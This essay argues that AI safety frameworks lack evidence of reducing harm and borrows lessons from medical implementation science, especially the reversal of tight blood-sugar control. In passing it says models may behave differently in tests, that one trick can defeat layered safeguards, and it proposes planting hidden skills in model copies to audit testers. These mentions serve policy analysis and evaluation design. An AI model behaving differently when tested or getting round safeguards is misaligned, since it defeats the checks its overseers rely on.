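Counting occasions instead of companies gives more data, but often not enough. A company that misses 26% of its deadlines in the long run would still meet every deadline in a year with ten of them about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect record on ten deadlines is therefore only weak evidence that the company will meet the next one, especially if meeting it would, for the first time, require giving up a major launch.

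Small numbers also make confidentiality harder. Widyahening and colleagues could promise anonymity to 399 doctors, but a survey of the chief safety officers at five companies can't offer much anonymity. Release dates are also a poor guide to when to measure, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals, which would include those models.

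### When the measure becomes the target

Once companies gain or lose something from an indicator, they have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. Some clinicians who received feedback did this by changing which patients counted, and a company can do it by changing which document counts.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an accusation by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. He says Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the weaker framework has no binding provisions on models that only its staff use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that a company needs some room in a document with legal force. But an auditor who checked only the weaker document could report full adherence without learning anything about internal use.

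Several of the indicators also become less reliable when outsiders praise or criticize companies based on them. If critics attack companies for every exception, staff will stop recording exceptions, and if outsiders praise a low number of triggers, testers have a reason to test less thoroughly. Evaluators can partly counter this by comparing indicators in pairs, such as the number of triggers met and the effort spent on testing, or the exceptions granted and the results of a search for unrecorded ones. A company that manipulates one indicator in a pair will often make the other look worse.

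The hand hygiene studies suggest that evaluators should choose dates at random after the fact and ask for the original logs, because companies behave best when they know which records will be examined. Hospitals can also reduce the observer effect by letting staff get used to observers. Evaluators who work in a company's offices all year might have the same effect, though they and the staff may also become reluctant to embarrass each other.

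## Is it worth spreading frameworks that have not been shown to reduce harm?

Some parts of these frameworks are worth spreading now, such as incident reporting and a named person with the power to stop a release, because they are cheap, unlikely to do harm and easy to reverse. Spreading particular danger thresholds or tests as if they were known to work is much harder to justify. Doctors made a similar mistake with a treatment for intensive care patients, and American hospitals barely changed their practice after a large trial found that it increased deaths.

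### The missing evidence

Implementation science normally starts with a practice that works. The hepatitis B vaccine prevents hepatitis B, so getting more doctors to give it prevents more disease. Nobody has shown that AI safety frameworks reduce harm. If they don't, clearer wording, training, audits and laws will help companies follow the frameworks more consistently without reducing harm.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that it is uncertain how well frontier safety frameworks work, and that there is little evidence on whether AI risk management works in the real world. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they carry them out, and there are no standard outside audits. Too few incidents are reported for researchers to tell whether risk management is reducing them. The evidence they reviewed ends in December 2025, and METR has since examined some of Anthropic's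 claims about risk. But a finding that a model is fairly safe doesn't show that the framework is the reason.

There is also little evidence that frontier frameworks set their thresholds in the right place. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, which these frameworks typically lack. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that many of their thresholds are only implied by a company's actions, such as restricting access to a model, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. A company could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still act too late. General frameworks have a similar problem. In the simulated lender, staff applied the NIST framework correctly every time but seldom described a plausible way to reduce the risk.

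### What happened with blood sugar

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even without diabetes, and patients with high blood sugar are more likely to die, so lowering it with insulin seemed sensible. In 2001, Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this treatment, *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, in one surgical unit in Leuven, Belgium. Staff kept blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in half the patients, which became known as tight control. They gave the others insulin only when their blood sugar rose above 215 mg/dL. In intensive care, 4.6% of patients under tight control died, compared with 8.0% of the others.

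The Leuven unit was unusual. Robert Wachter, an American hospital physician, points out in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009) that most of its patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery, and that each nurse looked after one patient rather than two, as is normal in the United States. In 2006 the Leuven researchers found no reduction in deaths among 1,200 non-surgical patients.

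Professional bodies had already begun to recommend lowering patients' blood sugar. In 2004, an international sepsis campaign advised keeping it below 150 mg/dL, based mainly on the Leuven trial, according to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) describes how two American medical associations recommended tight control for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008, citing grade A evidence.

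The NICE-SUGAR trial then tested tight control in 42 hospitals. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) reported one extra death for about every 38 patients who received tight control. Dangerously low blood sugar affected 6.8% of these patients, compared with 0.5% of the others. The table also includes a more recent analysis of pooled data from 20 trials.

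| Study | Patients | Died with tight control | Died with conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 (deaths in intensive care) | 1,548 | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 (deaths within 90 days) | 6,104 | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Pooled trials, 2024 (deaths in hospital) | 14,171 | 27.3% | 26.8% |

*A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that tight control makes little or no difference to deaths but more than triples the risk of severe low blood sugar. Tight control is also a lot of work. At Wachter's hospital, a nurse with two patients on the protocol spent about two hours of a 12-hour shift on it.

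Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. That share then grew by about 1.7% a quarter in relative terms, which would have taken it above 25% by 2009. The share didn't change after NICE-SUGAR. They used each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, so a unit could have relaxed its target without much effect on their figures. But low blood sugar fell by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so some units had probably become more careful.

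Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, found that none of the 49 units they studied had practised tight control before NICE-SUGAR, so there was nothing to reverse. Yet in an older survey, 41% of units had said they used it for at least some patients. A gap between endorsement and practice is bad only if the practice is good, and here the gap spared patients a useless risk. Wachter concludes that slow adoption gives the evidence time to mature. A commentary on Niven's study, summarised in ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015), similarly advised hospitals to introduce new practices gradually.

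Other intensive care findings have been reversed, as tight control was. Niven (2015) reviewed findings that researchers had tried to replicate in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* and found that 49% had been reversed. Researchers may be more likely to repeat studies they already doubt, so the rate for all findings could be lower.

### How far does the warning apply to AI?

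AI safety frameworks have less evidence behind them than tight blood sugar control had in 2001, when at least one randomised trial supported it. But they are less likely to cause direct harm. Too much insulin can kill a patient, while an ineffective safety test mostly wastes time. The greater danger is false confidence, since a model that passes a poor test may be released by a company that would otherwise have held it back. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team (people who search a system for weaknesses) may find nothing because it had too little access or time.

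Supporters can reply that many parts of AI frameworks come from industries that have used them for years. Risk registers, which list each risk and who is responsible for it, are common in cybersecurity. Several frontier frameworks rely on defence in depth, which combines independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infection.

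This is a good reason to try a practice, but not proof that it will work in AI. Tight control worked in Leuven and failed elsewhere, and the surgical checklist had disappointing results in Ontario. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, each of which stops 80% of dangerous requests. Fewer than 1% of these requests get through all three if the safeguards fail independently (0.2³ = 0.008), but 20% get through if the same trick defeats them all. Someone has to test the safeguards together to find out which case is closer to the truth.

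A second reply is that nobody should wait for proof when the harm would be rare and catastrophic. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% each year and frameworks would halve it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90% without frameworks and 95% with them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about whether frameworks worked, even though halving the risk would be very valuable.

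I find this convincing for catastrophic risks, but it could justify almost any precaution, including a useless one. It still matters how burdensome a precaution is and how easily people could drop it if it failed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed. The argument also doesn't justify the lack of evidence for general frameworks, because mistakes in hospital notes and unfair loan decisions are common enough to count, and thousands of organisations could take part in studies.

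For rare harms, researchers can measure something that happens earlier, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request. This is useful but can mislead. In NICE-SUGAR, tight control lowered average blood sugar from 144 to 115 mg/dL, but more patients died. *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist* makes the general point that a better process doesn't necessarily bring better health.

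### Studying use and effect together

Researchers can study how to get people to use a practice before they have proved that it works. *Effectiveness-implementation Hybrid Designs* (Curran, Bauer and colleagues, 2012) proposed three types of study that investigate effectiveness and adoption together. The examples in the table concern a system for reporting errors made by a hospital's AI.

| Type | Main question | Example |
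|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the practice work? Researchers also record what helps or hinders its use | Do errors fall after hospitals introduce reporting? Researchers also ask staff why they don't report |
| 2 | Does the practice work, and does a particular strategy get people to use it? | Do errors fall, and do monthly reminders increase reporting? |
| 3 | Which strategy gets people to use the practice? Researchers also record its effects | Do reminders or training increase reporting more? Researchers also track errors |

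Ten years later, *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* (Curran, Landes and colleagues, 2022) added four questions for choosing among the three hybrid types: how strong the evidence is, how much the practice needs adapting, how well researchers understand the barriers, and whether they have a strategy ready to test. It suggested type 1 or 2 when the evidence is weak and type 2 or 3 when it is strong. It also clarified that a hybrid study needn't be a randomised trial.

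Some practices are too risky for this approach. Another paper titled *Effectiveness-implementation hybrid designs*, written for quality improvement researchers, recommends it for practices with minimal risk, at least indirect evidence of benefit, and clear reasons to expect them to work in the new setting. Tight control would have failed the first condition because insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but incident reporting passes fairly easily.

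The trial of playbooks, reports and toolboxes proposed earlier is closest to type 3, because it mainly compares ways of getting hospitals to test their AI. A type 3 trial may be appropriate even though nobody has shown that testing helps patients. According to the *Proceedings of the 8th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Jeffrey Pyne, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, recommends type 3 when the evidence is incomplete and the benefit probably depends on how well staff carry out the practice. Both conditions apply to AI testing.

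### A study of incident reporting

Incident reporting would suit a type 1 study in hospitals that use AI to draft consultation notes. Researchers could randomly assign half the hospitals to start reporting now and the rest to start a year later. In the first group, doctors could report a serious error in a draft with one click. A named member of staff would have two weeks to investigate and decide whether to change the software's settings, train staff or stop using the tool for some patients.

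The main outcome would be the share of drafts with a serious error, meaning one that could affect treatment. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because a successful system would increase it. Doctors would check 200 randomly chosen drafts from each hospital without knowing which group the hospital was in. If 4% of drafts normally had a serious error, the study would need about 80 hospitals per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%, assuming that 1% of the variation was between hospitals. At five minutes a draft, the checking would take about 2,700 hours.

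The main confounder is change in the AI itself. A supplier might release a better version halfway through the study, and errors would fall whether or not anyone had reported them. Random assignment should spread such upgrades fairly evenly, but researchers should also match hospitals that use the same product and record which version wrote each draft. If a supplier fixes a fault that one hospital reported, hospitals in the waiting group benefit too, and the study would underestimate the value of reporting. Researchers should therefore log which fixes began with a report.

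They should also record what share of the sampled errors staff had already reported. If errors didn't fall and staff had reported only 2% of them, the hospitals had hardly tried the practice. If staff had reported 60%, the problem would more likely lie in the investigations or in reporting itself. If a trial measured only errors, its organisers couldn't tell these failures apart, and they might abandon a good idea or spend years promoting a bad one.

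A frontier developer could run a different kind of study to check whether its pre-release tests find what they are meant to find. It could train some copies of a model to have a hidden but harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, then give testers copies with and without the skill, without saying which were which. The company would measure the share of hidden skills the testers found, and could compare teams given one week with teams given four. Planted skills may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the result would be only a rough guide to how well real tests work.

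### What to promote now

The verdicts below are judgments based on the cost of each element, the harm it could do and the evidence so far.

| Element | Reason to promote it | Reason for doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Researchers need the data to judge everything else | Companies may hide embarrassing incidents | Promote now |
| A named person who can stop a release | Cheap, and gives staff somebody to warn | That person may never use the power | Promote now |
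| Layered safeguards | Attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than before | Many still succeed, and one trick may defeat several layers | Promote now and keep measuring |
| Testing before release | Test results have led companies to add safeguards | Models may behave differently in tests, and a pass can create false confidence | Promote testing, but treat each test as an experiment |
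| Danger thresholds | The company commits itself before it knows the result | There is no accepted way to link a model's abilities to real harm | Treat as an experiment |

Legislators should be most cautious about the last two. Esposito and colleagues warn against turning guidelines into official performance measures before there is good evidence for them, because hospitals' income and reputation then depend on following them. They say an American programme for improving surgery adopted tight blood sugar control as a measure, but Dale Bratzler, replying to Wachter, said the programme only asked hospitals to keep blood sugar at or below 200 mg/dL after heart surgery.

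California lets developers choose their own thresholds, which at least avoids forcing every company to use a test that may not work. A sensible compromise would be a law that requires testing and incident reports and has a regulator update the list of acceptable tests.

A threshold treated as an experiment should still be mandatory. It needs the fixed review date suggested earlier and a result, stated in advance, that would show it had failed, because people rarely drop a bad practice on their own. Niven found that waiting for doctors to stop was the most common approach and the least successful. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* describes a London hospital where doctors stopped using a sepsis drug when a negative trial coincided with the drug's withdrawal, but blood sugar practice changed only gradually.

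AI companies may abandon a safeguard too soon because it delays a profitable release. Before dropping a threshold, a company should therefore have to show an outside reviewer that the threshold has failed or that the company has something better.
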